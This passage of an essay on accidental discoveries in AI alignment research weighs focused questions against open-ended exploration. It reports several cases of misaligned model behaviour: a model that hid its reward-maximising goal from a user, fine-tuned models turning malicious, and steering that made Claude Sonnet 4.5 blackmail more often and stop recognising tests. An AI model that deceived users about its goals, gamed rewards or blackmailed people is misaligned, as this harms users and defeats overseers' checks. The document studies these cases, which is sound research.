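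It is also unclear whether a finding about Anthropic's "helpful-only" models was accidental. Anthropic trains these models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure what its models could do without safeguards. According to Evans, some of them turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic hadn't intended. The models had a definite safety purpose, but Evans doesn't say whether the people who found the tendencies were looking for them.

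### Findings that came from play

Some findings came from people who had no experiment in mind. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were swapping tricks on the forum 4chan and noticed that the model did better at arithmetic if they got a character to work through the steps. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who was collecting examples of what GPT-3 could do, credits them with the discovery. In January 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei published a systematic study of the technique, now called chain-of-thought prompting.

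This is the best counterexample on the list, because the finding matters a great deal to safety and the people who made it were playing a game. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes researchers asking the Anthropic model that cheated on coding tasks about its goals. In its reasoning, the model wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this, but it told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. Evans thinks this kind of monitoring is useful now but isn't sure it will stay reliable.

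The players found the trick first, without pay, but it took a research group to measure when it worked and by how much. Another Google group had also studied models that write out intermediate steps in 2021, so the field might have arrived at the technique without the game.

The other example comes from Anthropic, which let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other before releasing the model in May 2025, with little instruction beyond the freedom to discuss what they liked. The conversations regularly drifted towards consciousness, then gratitude, then spiritual language and sometimes near silence. Anthropic reported that it hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this. The exercise had a purpose, as part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare, but the method was to let the models talk and see what came up. A narrower question would probably have prevented the drift by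 giving them something specific to discuss.

The researchers then found the same drift within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations in some of their automated safety tests, even though those models had been given tasks. This was relevant to alignment because it showed that long exchanges between models can wander far from what anyone asked for. That concern had not prompted the original experiment.

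### The two tallies

| Finding | Question at the time | Did the question come from alignment? | What was unplanned | Who noticed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | How does a network tell objects apart? | No | The picture didn't visibly change | Szegedy | Tests on other networks |
| Sentiment neuron | Does predicting text teach useful features? | No | One unit held most of the information | Radford's team | Cheap; the network already existed |
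| Boat race | How well do agents play racing games? | Partly | Points didn't reward finishing | Not recorded | A post with possible remedies |
| Glitch tokens | Which prompts produce a chosen output? | Partly | Odd strings near the centre | Rumbelow and Watkins | Tracing the strings to their source |
| Sonnet 4.5 audit | How misaligned is the model? | Yes | The rate fell to 0% | Anthropic's auditors | Steering |
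| Old bird names | What explains earlier odd results? | Partly | A 19th-century persona | Evans's group | Still under way |
| Step-by-step reasoning | None | No | Better arithmetic in a game | Players | Formal studies by others |
| Conversations between Claudes | None beyond seeing what happened | No | A drift to spiritual talk | Anthropic researchers | A check of other tests |

Six of the eight findings came from work with an experimental aim. One had an aim that clearly came from alignment, and three had an aim that partly did. Grokking and emergent misalignment also came from work with an experimental aim, but grokking's aim had nothing to do with alignment, and emergent misalignment's came partly from it. Of all ten findings, eight came from work with an experimental aim, and one had an aim that came from alignment, or five if "partly" counts.

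So the cases favour having a definite question more than they favour backchaining, though how much more depends on the borderline cases. The backchaining total would probably be low whatever the method's merits, because few people worked on alignment in 2013 or 2017. All three findings in the table that came from alignment researchers' own experiments since 2023 have at least a partial "yes" for backchaining. The total for definite questions is biased upward, because an evening of play usually leaves no record, unlike a project, which leaves papers and people who can describe it.

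The six questions also varied a lot in how specific they were. Szegedy's was broad enough that someone could fairly call his work exploratory. Nanda's team would want a proxy task, and only the sentiment, boat-race and Sonnet 4.5 projects clearly had a number to aim at. In the last two, a team that checked only that number would have missed the discovery, because the boat's score was better than a human's and Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate was perfect.

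## Can success stories show which way of working is better?

Eight of the ten lucky findings came from people who had a definite question, but that could be because researchers spend most of their time on definite questions. Similarly, cars have more crashes than motorcycles because people drive them more, even though motorcycles are more dangerous per mile. To compare the two ways of working, we need to divide each one's share of the lucky findings by its share of researchers' time.

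### Findings per hour

As an invented example, suppose that 100 units of research time led to 12 lucky findings, 10 from aimed projects and 2 from open-ended exploration. If aimed projects took up 90 units, they produced one finding every 9 units, while exploration produced one every 5. Exploration was then 1.8 times as productive, although it produced only a sixth of the findings. If aimed projects took up 60 units, they produced one finding every 6 units and exploration produced one every 20, so aimed projects were about 3.3 times as productive. The two are equally productive if aimed projects took up about 83% of the time, which matches their share of the findings (10 out of 12).

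Twelve cases is also a very small sample. If the two ways of working were equally productive per hour and aimed work took 90% of the hours, exploration would still produce two or more of the 12 findings about a third of the time by chance. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that could plausibly have led to a count of 10 out of 12.

| Aimed work's share of the hours | Best estimate | What 12 cases allow |
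|---|---|---|
| 60% | Aimed work 3.3 times as productive | From exploration 1.4 times as productive to aimed work 31 times |
| 83% | Equal | From exploration 4.7 times as productive to aimed work 9.4 times |
| 90% | Exploration 1.8 times as productive | From exploration 8.4 times as productive to aimed work 5.2 times |

Every row is consistent with the two ways of working being equally good. A list like this could show which is better only if aimed work took less than about 52% or more than about 98% of the hours. This also assumes the 12 findings are a fair sample, but people remember the famous ones.

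Even an exact rate of accidental discoveries per hour wouldn't be enough for a researcher to decide how to spend next month. The rate is an average over past hours, and the next hour of exploration may bring less than that if the few people who explore now are unusually good at it. The rate also leaves out planned results, which focused projects usually produce as well, so those projects could have fewer accidents per hour and still be the better use of time.

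### How alignment researchers spend their hours

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research is focused and how much is open-ended. The closest thing is a March 2022 survey on which AI tools would help alignment researchers. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports that the 22 respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. Their answers varied widely. One person spent 70 to 75% of their interpretability time coding and debugging, another spent 60% of their time thinking alone, and a third spent 20% "staring into space and letting ideas bubble up".

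None of this shows how many hours went to focused work and how many to open-ended exploration, because a researcher may write code to test a stated hypothesis or to chase a hunch. One respondent spent about half their time programming experiments and 15% developing ideas, and guessed that the ideas probably had the highest impact. This is one person's impression, but judging which way of working is better requires this kind of comparison between impact and time spent.

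Head counts don't help either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, but it doesn't divide them between open-ended exploration and focused research.

Even with good records, it would be hard to count the hours spent on open-ended exploration and on focused research. AI Dungeon players noticed that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it worked step by step, which adds one finding for exploration. The matching hours are presumably all the evenings that everyone spent playing with GPT-3, which makes play look very unproductive. If those evenings don't count as research, exploration is credited with a major discovery and no hours. Betley's unplanned question to his insecure-code model raises the opposite problem. The question took moments to type, so exploration seems to have a very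 high rate of discovery, but only if the months of work that produced the model count as focused research.

### Failures and near misses

A list of lucky findings leaves out the people who worked in the same way and found nothing. Paul Ehrlich's drug Salvarsan, one of Yaqub's examples, was the 606th preparation in its series. The first 605 are remembered because the next one worked, and a chemist who gave up after 605 failures would not be on the list.

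This makes it risky to copy the habits of successful people. In the 1930s, a researcher named Rossman asked 259 inventors whether chance had played any part in their inventing, and 75 said it had. *The Structure of Serendipity* (De Rond and Thietart, 2005) quotes his conclusion that "lucky accidents only happen to those who deserve them", since nearly all of the accidents came after a long and careful search. But Rossman looked at accidents that had led to something. Inventors who searched just as long and had no luck have no accident to report, so his evidence can't show that persistence brings lucky accidents. The same caution applies to the grokking team, whose tests on unseen sums caught the late jump. Such tests are routine in machine learning, and most teams that run them don't discover anything strange.

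Other people see something important but don't pursue it. Yaqub describes a student named Scott, who reported in his master's dissertation that a secretion from the pancreas controls how the body uses sugar. His supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the text before publication. Years later the supervisor wrote to Scott and accepted much of the blame for discouraging him.

Missing cases distort the comparison only if one way of working loses a larger share of its findings than the other, and either might. People on aimed projects may ignore anomalies because, as Yaqub suggests, their funders and future reviewers have committed them to a target. Exploration may lose more because play often goes unrecorded. Suppose, in the invented example, that two-thirds of aimed findings reach the list but only one-third of open-ended ones do. The true totals are then 15 aimed and 6 open-ended findings,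 and the break-even share of hours falls from 83% to 71%. If the rates are swapped, the totals are 30 and 3, and the break-even share rises to 91%.

### Aims and accidents in retrospect

The labels on the list are also uncertain, because people usually decide what a project was aiming at after they know what it found. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he discovered Teflon, which was at first too expensive to be useful. The developers of the atomic bomb later used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive gas. Yaqub calls the discovery Stephanian, one of his untargeted types, while Teflon had no use, and Walpolian, a targeted type, once it had solved the gasket problem. Plunkett had a target the whole time, so the label changed without any change in how he worked.

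Official records don't settle whether a discovery was accidental. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA without being formally assigned to it. De Rond and Thietart report that both men disguised some of their DNA work by relating it to other projects in the laboratory, including one on a tobacco virus. Someone relying on the paperwork might have classified the discovery as an accident of virus research, although the two had wanted to find the structure of DNA from the start. Grant proposals have a similar weakness, since applicants write what they think will win funding.

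With so few cases, a single disputed label can reverse the result. If aimed work took 90% of the hours in the invented example, exploration was 1.8 times as productive. If one of exploration's two findings is relabeled as aimed, aimed work becomes about 1.2 times as productive as exploration. If one aimed finding is relabeled as exploration instead, exploration becomes three times as productive as aimed work.

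Stories of accidental discovery can themselves be doubtful. Many of Yaqub's examples came from Merton's archive, and Merton acknowledged that many of the short anecdotes in it were understated, exaggerated or apocryphal. He wrote reminders in the margins to check whether they were true, but mostly never managed to satisfy himself. The discovery of Viagra may have owed less to luck than in the popular story, in which men in trials of a heart drug reported erections. By de Rond and Thietart's account, some of Pfizer's scientists had become increasingly aware that the drug was likely to have this use, and the company lost its British patent in 2000 because the use was obvious.

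Scientific papers, by contrast, tend to understate the role of accidents. Authors leave out the dead ends and arrange the rest as a logical argument, which led the biologist Peter Medawar to ask whether the scientific paper is a fraud. The physicist Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe how his work had actually unfolded because, he said, he couldn't do so in regular journals. Researchers may also worry that admitting an accident will make them look less competent.

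Tidied write-ups probably inflate the share of focused work. If the write-up of a focused project leaves out an accident, the project still counts as focused and is only missing from the list of lucky findings. But the write-up of an exploratory project usually adds a research question to the introduction, so even if the accident later comes out in an interview, it will seem to have happened while the researchers were working on that question.

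### Would somebody else have found it?

Some discoveries were about to happen anyway. If another group would have made the same finding a few months later by a different method, the first group's method explains little beyond why that group was first. The opening post of an online discussion, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, starts from this point and recommends that researchers who want to have a large impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. It offers a few tentative examples, including Claude Shannon's information theory and penicillin.

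Penicillin is a poor example because several people observed the effect of moulds on bacteria, but few had the means to follow it up. According to de Rond and Thietart, at least seven scientists had confirmed the effect decades before Alexander Fleming. Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, described successful animal tests of a penicillin-based antibiotic in an 1897 dissertation, but died of tuberculosis before he could take the work further. Fleming never managed to purify penicillin and published nothing on it after 1931. A group at Oxford developed the drug several years later.

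PCR, a method for copying DNA, had no such delay. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983 while driving, but the invention may not have depended on a wandering mind. He admitted that every step had been done before, and the geneticist Stanley Fields considers the invention inevitable because all the chemicals and procedures were available by the early 1980s.

It is hard to show that a discovery was ahead of its time. One reply in the discussion points out that the best evidence is a long period of neglect, as with Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, but neglect also means that the discovery had little effect. Another reply argues that even a small head start matters if important discoveries have to come in sequence, because making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year too.

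Emergent misalignment allows a direct check, because a different group published a similar result in the same month. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) at the University of Stuttgart fine-tuned models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They then deliberately tested whether a model trained to mislead people about facts would also become harmful in other ways. They used 100 misleading question-and-answer pairs and 150 prompts on subjects such as religion and gender equality, and an automatic classifier scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

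The Stuttgart group's finding is weaker than that of Betley's group. Many of the Stuttgart prompts were provocative, whereas the insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The Stuttgart group also scored only the most toxic of ten answers to each prompt, and compared its models with the originals but not with models fine-tuned on correct trivia. Fine-tuning can change toxicity without any bad examples, as *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) had already found in other models after small amounts of training on harmless data. Part of the increase in toxicity that the Stuttgart group measured may therefore have nothing to do with deception.

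Still, Vaugrante and colleagues had the main idea. They suggested that the models had inferred distorted norms from distorted facts, and called for more experiments on why. They got there by asking a planned question, using the same model as Betley. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, similarly argues that many apparently accidental discoveries come soon after a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. Here the tool was a service that let outsiders fine-tune a very capable model. Betley's accident probably brought the full finding forward by some months, but it is weak evidence that only an accident could have produced it.

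### Does serendipity favour basic research?

Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research, which has no particular practical goal, or weaken the case for targeted research, because Walpolian and Mertonian accidents happen to people who have a target.

That is enough to support the conclusion, because the word "necessarily" makes it modest. If even a few well-documented accidents happened in targeted work, "discoveries are often accidental" does not by itself imply "research should have no target." Yaqub left his stories unverified, but this matters little because the argument depends on only some of them being true.

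He also says that if serendipity is just as prevalent in targeted research as in untargeted research, the rationale for basic science seems weaker. Whether this is right depends on what "prevalent" means. If it means an equal number of accidents, we can't draw a conclusion without knowing how much research of each kind there was. If it means an equal number per hour or per dollar, the point is sound, because targeted research would then offer the same accidents plus its planned results. Yaqub's database doesn't record hours or dollars. In a 2015 conference abstract with Bhaven Sampat, Yaqub described serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact" and proposed to compare the diseases that American medical grants were meant to address with the papers and drugs that resulted. Grant records are better suited to the question because they include unsuccessful projects.

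Yaqub also allows that the size of discoveries may matter more than their number, which is the best argument for open-ended exploration. He traces a chain of discoveries that starts with the bark of a Peruvian tree, the source of the malaria drug quinine. In the 1850s William Perkin was trying to make quinine artificially when he accidentally made a dye. Ehrlich later found that dyes could stain bacteria selectively, which suggested that chemicals might also kill them selectively, and this idea motivated the search for antibiotics. Yaqub counts eight accidents, perhaps more, between the tree and mass-produced penicillin, and a handful of such discoveries could outweigh hundreds of small ones. In the invented example, if each of the two open-ended findings were worth ten of the others, the break-even share of hours would fall from 83% to 33%. But several people in the quinine chain, including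 Perkin, were working toward a specific goal, so the example is better evidence that size matters than that large discoveries come from exploration.

He also argues that companies will spend less on research than would be good for everyone, because a company may find something unexpected that it can't use but a rival can. This is a reason for governments to fund research, whether or not the research has a target.

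In a review of the book on serendipity that Merton wrote with Elinor Barber, Heinze (2005) instead takes their discussion as a warning against the view that scientific progress can be planned. The two lessons are compatible, because a researcher can choose a question carefully without being able to plan the answer.

### What a single case can establish

An individual case can still be good evidence about what a particular discovery needed. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, liked to tell a story about ultraviolet light, which kills bacteria. Many scientists had carefully measured how many bacteria survive it, always under the same lighting. Two others, Kelner and Dulbecco, were sloppier and put their plates sometimes near the window and sometimes not. They discovered that daylight changes the survival rate.

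Nobody could have noticed this unless the lighting varied, however many hours went into careful or sloppy work and whatever Kelner and Dulbecco hoped to find. Anyone can test this by keeping some plates in the dark. Salvador Luria, another biologist, concluded from such cases that untidy experiments are often productive, provided the researcher knows where the untidiness is and can trace a surprise back to it.

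Other claims of this kind are harder to check. Watson believed he would have kept trying the wrong pairing of DNA's components if he had not shared an office with Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who told him the textbook diagrams were wrong. The claim has some support, because Maurice Wilkins's rival laboratory in London had nobody like Donohue, but the two laboratories differed in many other ways. Fleming's mould seems to have needed a cold spell followed by warm weather, and nobody can repeat that summer under different conditions.

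Accidental discoveries in machine learning are much easier to repeat. Researchers can shorten a training run and see whether grokking disappears, or shrink the set of insecure code examples, as Betley's group did, and see whether the misalignment fades. Such experiments can show what one route to a discovery required, but they can't rule out other routes. The Stuttgart group, for example, saw a milder effect after training on only 100 wrong answers to trivia questions. Noticing the problem may have taken several thousand examples of insecure code but fewer examples of another kind.

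## What is the best case for open-ended exploration?

The usual argument for open-ended exploration starts from the claim that nobody can foresee the largest advances or what people will do with them. A researcher who chooses projects for their expected impact will then pass over the work that leads to such advances, because her estimates leave out benefits she can't foresee. Defenders of exploration conclude that some research should follow curiosity. They need an argument like this because lists of past successes can't show how often exploration succeeds.

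The conclusion is only that some research should be open-ended. But even if people who choose projects for their expected impact miss the big discoveries, people who follow their curiosity might miss them too.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that important science often comes from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". He was commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post in which Neel Nanda's team argues for goal-directed work. The post asks researchers to start from a theory of change, meaning an account of how their work would help advanced AI go well, and favours work that pays off within about ten years. Ngo expects this way of thinking to steer people away from important science.

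Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how an understanding of mechanics or evolution would change the world. He then adds a ten-year limit, with the sense of scarcity and tension it would bring. He calls this a provocative version of his claim. The fairly ordinary point behind it is that a discovery can make things possible that nobody could have described beforehand, as electricity did.

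However, Newton knew he wanted to explain how planets and falling bodies move, even though he couldn't have named the uses of his mechanics. Like grokking, his example is evidence against backchaining, but it isn't evidence against starting with a question. He was also curious about alchemy, and spent years on it without comparable results. A theory of change might have led him to drop both subjects, but curiosity gave him no way to tell which would lead to important discoveries.

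In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) replied to Nanda's team with the story of Galileo's telescope, which has a similar catch. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had a thriving trade in spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, improved the magnification from three times to twenty, and showed the Venetian senators ships that were fifty miles away. They doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to look there, and saw moons around Jupiter.

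In the first version of Bau's post, Galileo was just curious. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added context on Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. In the corrected version, Galileo had a question but no use in mind for the answer. Another reader suggested that he was curious about Jupiter because the telescope made definite answers possible. The telescope came out of the spectacle trade, so the story supports practical work almost as well as it supports curiosity.

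Researchers have also been bad at predicting which parts of AI would matter. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that generating text was once a niche topic and now practically defines AI, and that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic almost overnight in 2022. Its author hesitates to dismiss whole areas for fear of steering people away from something important, and prefers to judge one claim at a time. This poor record of prediction is a good reason to keep unfashionable topics alive, but research on them can still focus on definite questions.

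In alignment, the argument is often a call for variety. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a post from the alignment start-up Conjecture, says no current proposal looks good enough to bet on, but still argues for trying many weird, partly wrong approaches. Copernicus's model didn't at first predict observations as well as the older one did, and computer science emerged from a dry debate about the foundations of mathematics. No single researcher is good at finding every kind of evidence, so the field needs people who look in different places.

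A commenter on that post raised what may be the hardest objection to the argument. Alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, so it isn't enough for their ideas to be useful for something else. The debate about the foundations of mathematics greatly advanced human knowledge and led to computers, but the mathematicians had wanted a proof that mathematics was complete and consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that they couldn't have one. If alignment research went the same way, people might get a new science and still have unsafe AI.

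One answer is to explore subjects close to alignment. Dmitry Vaintrob wants alignment researchers to do good research on AI and fill gaps in their understanding before they commit to a definite plan. He argues that they understand AI much better than they did a few years ago and can't know what they will understand next. A surprise about how neural networks learn is more likely to help with alignment than a surprise in an unrelated field such as rubber chemistry. But a researcher who chooses a topic for this reason is already reasoning from the goal, if only loosely.

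### Does most progress come in small steps?

Ngo's comment also criticised a generation of AI safety researchers for a "marginalist" mindset, by which he meant that they seek small reductions in risk and no longer try to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Nanda's team credits with shaping its views, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginalist approaches. He argued that people who think such approaches can succeed should generally lean towards them.

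The first half of Shah's reply has the same weakness as a list of lucky findings. Most people work in small steps, so most progress would come from small steps even if big leaps were more productive per hour. The second half is more persuasive because it is conditional. If small steps are enough to make AI safe, there is little reason to gamble on a breakthrough.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two different things. One was work whose benefits are mainly political, such as alarming demonstrations for legislators. The other was engineering, which tries to make models better aligned without a deep understanding of them. He wants more of what he calls science, and gives two signs of it. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it worked, people would know so in advance. Shah repeated his claim with "engineering" in place of "marginalist",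 and pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

Ngo and Shah still disagree about whether engineering can be relied on. Ngo accepts that it might reduce the risk, but thinks this would involve "getting lucky" and that engineering can easily do harm. He is unsure whether tests of dangerous capabilities, or almost any work on governance, do more good than harm. Shah replies that any action could backfire, even a donation to a good charity, and that engineering work as a whole reduces the risk substantially.

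Shah also found Ngo's position odd because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks the chance of success in complicated situations usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If a piece of engineering multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, a 50% chance rises to 60%, but a 1% chance rises only to about 1.5%. So someone who thinks disaster is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible should expect ordinary improvements to help a lot. Ngo acknowledges that his combination of views is rare. He could defend it by arguing that people can't tell which changes are improvements, a possibility Shah mentions but considers exotic.

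Ngo wants researchers to be free to choose deep questions without first explaining what the answers are for. He also wants to rely less on luck, which makes him an unusual ally for people who defend exploration with stories of lucky findings. The discovery of grokking fits his view reasonably well, since the team wanted to know why large networks do more than memorise, but the AI Dungeon players' discovery of the step-by-step trick doesn't fit it at all.

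### Searching without a goal

The best experimental support for open-ended search comes from simulated robots. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried to get a program to evolve a small neural network that could steer a robot through a maze. Such a program tries many networks, picks the best, and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next round.

The usual way to pick parents is to choose the robots closest to the exit when time runs out. This fails badly in a deceptive maze, where the routes that lead towards the exit are dead ends and the right route starts by leading away from it. The program keeps breeding robots that end up against the wall nearest the exit, and it discards any that set off along the right route because they score worse at first.

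Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. The program records where each robot stops, and keeps an archive of places where earlier robots stopped. A robot's score is its average distance from the nearest of these points:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest stopping points, among both the current robots and the archive. With k set to 3 and distances of 2, 3 and 4, the score would be 3. The first robot to reach a dead end scores well, but later robots that stop there score close to zero, so the program breeds robots that go elsewhere, and eventually one reaches the exit.

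In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, the program that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Picking parents at random succeeded in 4, so in this maze rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than random selection.

In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the lesson to science, education and careers. They argue that any sufficiently ambitious goal is deceptive, because the stepping stones towards it don't resemble it. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer. They also cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One visitor evolved a picture of a car from another user's alien face, which nobody looking for a car would have chosen. Stanley and Lehman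 advise collecting interesting stepping stones without asking where they lead.

Lehman and Stanley found some of novelty search's limits themselves. When they opened up the maze's outer wall, robots could wander into empty space and stop in places that were novel but useless, and novelty search also failed in most runs. They later tried a version that bred only from robots that met some minimal requirement. Other researchers found that novelty search depends heavily on which aspect of behaviour the program compares. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, which are very relevant to getting out of a maze. If they had compared how often each robot turned left, the program could have kept finding novel behaviour without any robot leaving the first corridor.

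Research seems closer to the open field than to the walled maze, because there are always more odd facts to collect. A researcher also has to decide what counts as interesting, as Lehman and Stanley did when they chose the final position, and this takes some idea of what matters. Stanley and Lehman trust human judgment to make that decision, but their experiment can't test whether they are right to, because they made the decision for the program before it started.

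The simulation also differs from scientific research in that it can easily test thousands of robots and automatically check whether each has reached the exit. A scientist has no comparable check for whether she has found something important, which is why noticing and following up an anomaly take so much skill. The losing method is also a poor stand-in for focused research. It measured the straight-line distance to the exit and could not take walls into account, whereas people who work backwards from a goal can plan a detour.

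Still, the deceptive maze illustrates a real danger in focused projects. In OpenAI's boat race and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, the measure improved while what people cared about did not. The experiment is good evidence against following a single measure of progress without checking whether it still tracks the goal, but weak evidence against having a goal.

### Friday evenings

Few researchers get thousands of tries, but the physicist Andre Geim succeeded three times in about two dozen, by the count in his 2010 Nobel lecture, *Random Walk to Graphene*. Over about fifteen years, he and his colleagues set aside some time, often on Friday evenings, for experiments that had little to do with their main work. Most failed, but they levitated water and a living frog in a strong magnetic field, made a sticky tape modelled on a gecko's feet, and isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.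 He and Konstantin Novoselov won the Nobel Prize for their work on graphene.

Geim's rate was roughly one hit in eight tries, which he considered remarkably high. With so few tries, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The typical rate is probably lower, because Geim reported his in a Nobel lecture, and we are less likely to hear from physicists whose Friday evening experiments found nothing. Even at Geim's rate, someone who tried five such experiments would have about a 50% chance of getting no hits.

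The Friday experiments also had some direction. The graphene work began as an attempt to make graphite as thin as possible to see how it conducted electricity. Geim first had a student polish down a block of graphite, but the speck that remained was still far too thick. A colleague then showed the group the adhesive tape used to clean graphite before putting it under a microscope, and the flakes stuck to the tape were much thinner. In Yaqub's terms, this is closer to Mertonian serendipity than to an untargeted search.

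Geim ran his experiments alongside a laboratory's ordinary research, which supplied the magnet, salaries and skilled colleagues. They are therefore better evidence for giving researchers some time for side projects than for full-time exploration. Side projects can also require few extra resources, and if one in two dozen leads to a discovery like graphene, the failures hardly matter.

### How Lindsey's team explores

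Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic gives exploration a bigger role and saves objective tasks mainly for a final check. According to Nanda's team, the Anthropic team's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 started when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often. The episode supports both focused research and exploration, because the audit had a definite purpose but was rescued by an experiment that someone tried out of curiosity.

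It's a good example of why Lindsey is wary of concentrating on a measurable task too early. If the researchers had set out to maximise blackmail, they would have kept adjusting the steering until blackmail appeared, and could no longer have treated the result as a discovery about the model. They could safely aim for the smaller target of stopping the model from recognising tests. But that target left too much open, because many ways of steering stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail. The team had to explore further to understand why.

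Christina Lu's project on the Assistant had no objective tasks until late. The team looked for the direction in which the model's internal activity varied most across characters, and found that it appeared to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They needed this finding before they could test whether holding the model at the Assistant end would make it resist manipulation better and flatter users less, without losing ability. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu had tried to write down such tasks at the start.

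Nanda's team gives two reasons for Lindsey's success. Lindsey's team is among the first to look inside new frontier models and has access to private data about their training, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. It also has good taste in which leads to follow. Nanda's team thinks these advantages justify relaxing its usual limits on curiosity, but doesn't expect most of its readers to have them.

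Taste is hard to judge before the results are in, so crediting successful exploration to taste is almost circular. Access is easier to check, and it suggests that exploration works best where few people have looked. Betley's group had this kind of access in late 2024, to an odd fine-tuned version of a very capable model that nobody else had put questions to.

### Is there too much curiosity already?

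Nanda's team accepts much of the argument for exploration. The team thinks it "might be true" that the most important insights come from undirected work, and wants some fraction of the field to do it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of this work, because many of them enjoy it most. On this view, the next researcher who asks for advice should move towards practical work, even if the field would be worse off with no curious people in it.

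Researchers may do too much open-ended exploration because they enjoy it, but their enjoyment doesn't show that they do, and nobody has measured the hours they spend on it. Funders, employers and reviewers tend to prefer projects with a stated goal, which discourages exploration. Nanda's team finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks completely.

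Ngo's comment amounts to the opposite diagnosis. In AI safety, he sees capability tests, forecasts, safety cases and proposals for legislation, but very few people trying to understand intelligence. He suspects that the growing influence of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to compare ways of doing good by their results, steered his generation away from aiming at scientific breakthroughs.

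Both diagnoses could be right because they describe different groups of researchers. Nanda's team is describing interpretability, which attracts people who like puzzles, while Ngo is mostly describing the rest of the field. Interpretability researchers might therefore benefit from being more practical, and people who write capability tests from being more curious. But Ngo fears that interpretability is giving up the ambition he values most.

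Nanda's team has another reply, which applies even if exploration is undersupplied. It thinks the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, not persevering with them. Other people have worked as patiently as Darwin for decades on ideas that came to nothing, and a defender of curiosity needs to explain how to tell the great ideas from the others in time. Ngo advises looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where ideas can be tested quickly. Neural networks are an excellent subject by that standard, since an experiment can take an afternoon. But Nanda's team wants quick feedback from proxy tasks too.

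### Did curiosity create the danger?

A third commenter under the post agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important science, but objected that it was also the main force behind progress in AI until perhaps the last few years, when money and power took over. Curiosity was therefore also behind the risk that alignment researchers are trying to reduce. The commenter would hesitate to encourage more of it, even among safety researchers, because people who don't think carefully about strategy can make things worse without noticing.

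Ngo argues that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aim on hold when it turned to deep learning and ever larger models in pursuit of measurable results. On this view, chasing benchmark scores did more to create the danger than curiosity did. He warns that it is easy to fit such a story to the past, and suggests checking whether researchers were slow to adopt deep learning because critics said it explained nothing about the mind. He suspects they were, but hadn't looked it up.

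The lucky findings don't fit his answer neatly. Alec Radford's team at OpenAI found the sentiment neuron while exploring what a network learns from unlabelled text. A year later Radford led the work on the first GPT model, which also learned mainly from unlabelled text, and OpenAI then scaled up the approach. Step-by-step reasoning started in a game, was then described in a research paper, and later became a standard part of the strongest models. In both cases curious people found the approach, and companies with benchmarks and budgets developed it.

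The commenter also doubted that intuition can guide people well in a complicated, fast-changing world, and thought that good strategy needs a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences. Ngo asked for examples of such reasoning going well. The commenter offered a few, including economics and the game theory of nuclear deterrence, but conceded that people are very bad at it. Ngo replied that if so, they should prefer strategies that need less of it, and that humanity has solved many big problems without much of it. The commenter thought those successes came when the world moved more slowly and people had time to learn from their mistakes.

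Asking for a stated benefit only when an experiment could make AI more capable would be a compromise, but it would be hard to apply. The AI Dungeon players couldn't have said whether their experiments could do that, and the worst consequences of a discovery are as hard to foresee as the best.

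## What is the best case for focused work with open eyes?

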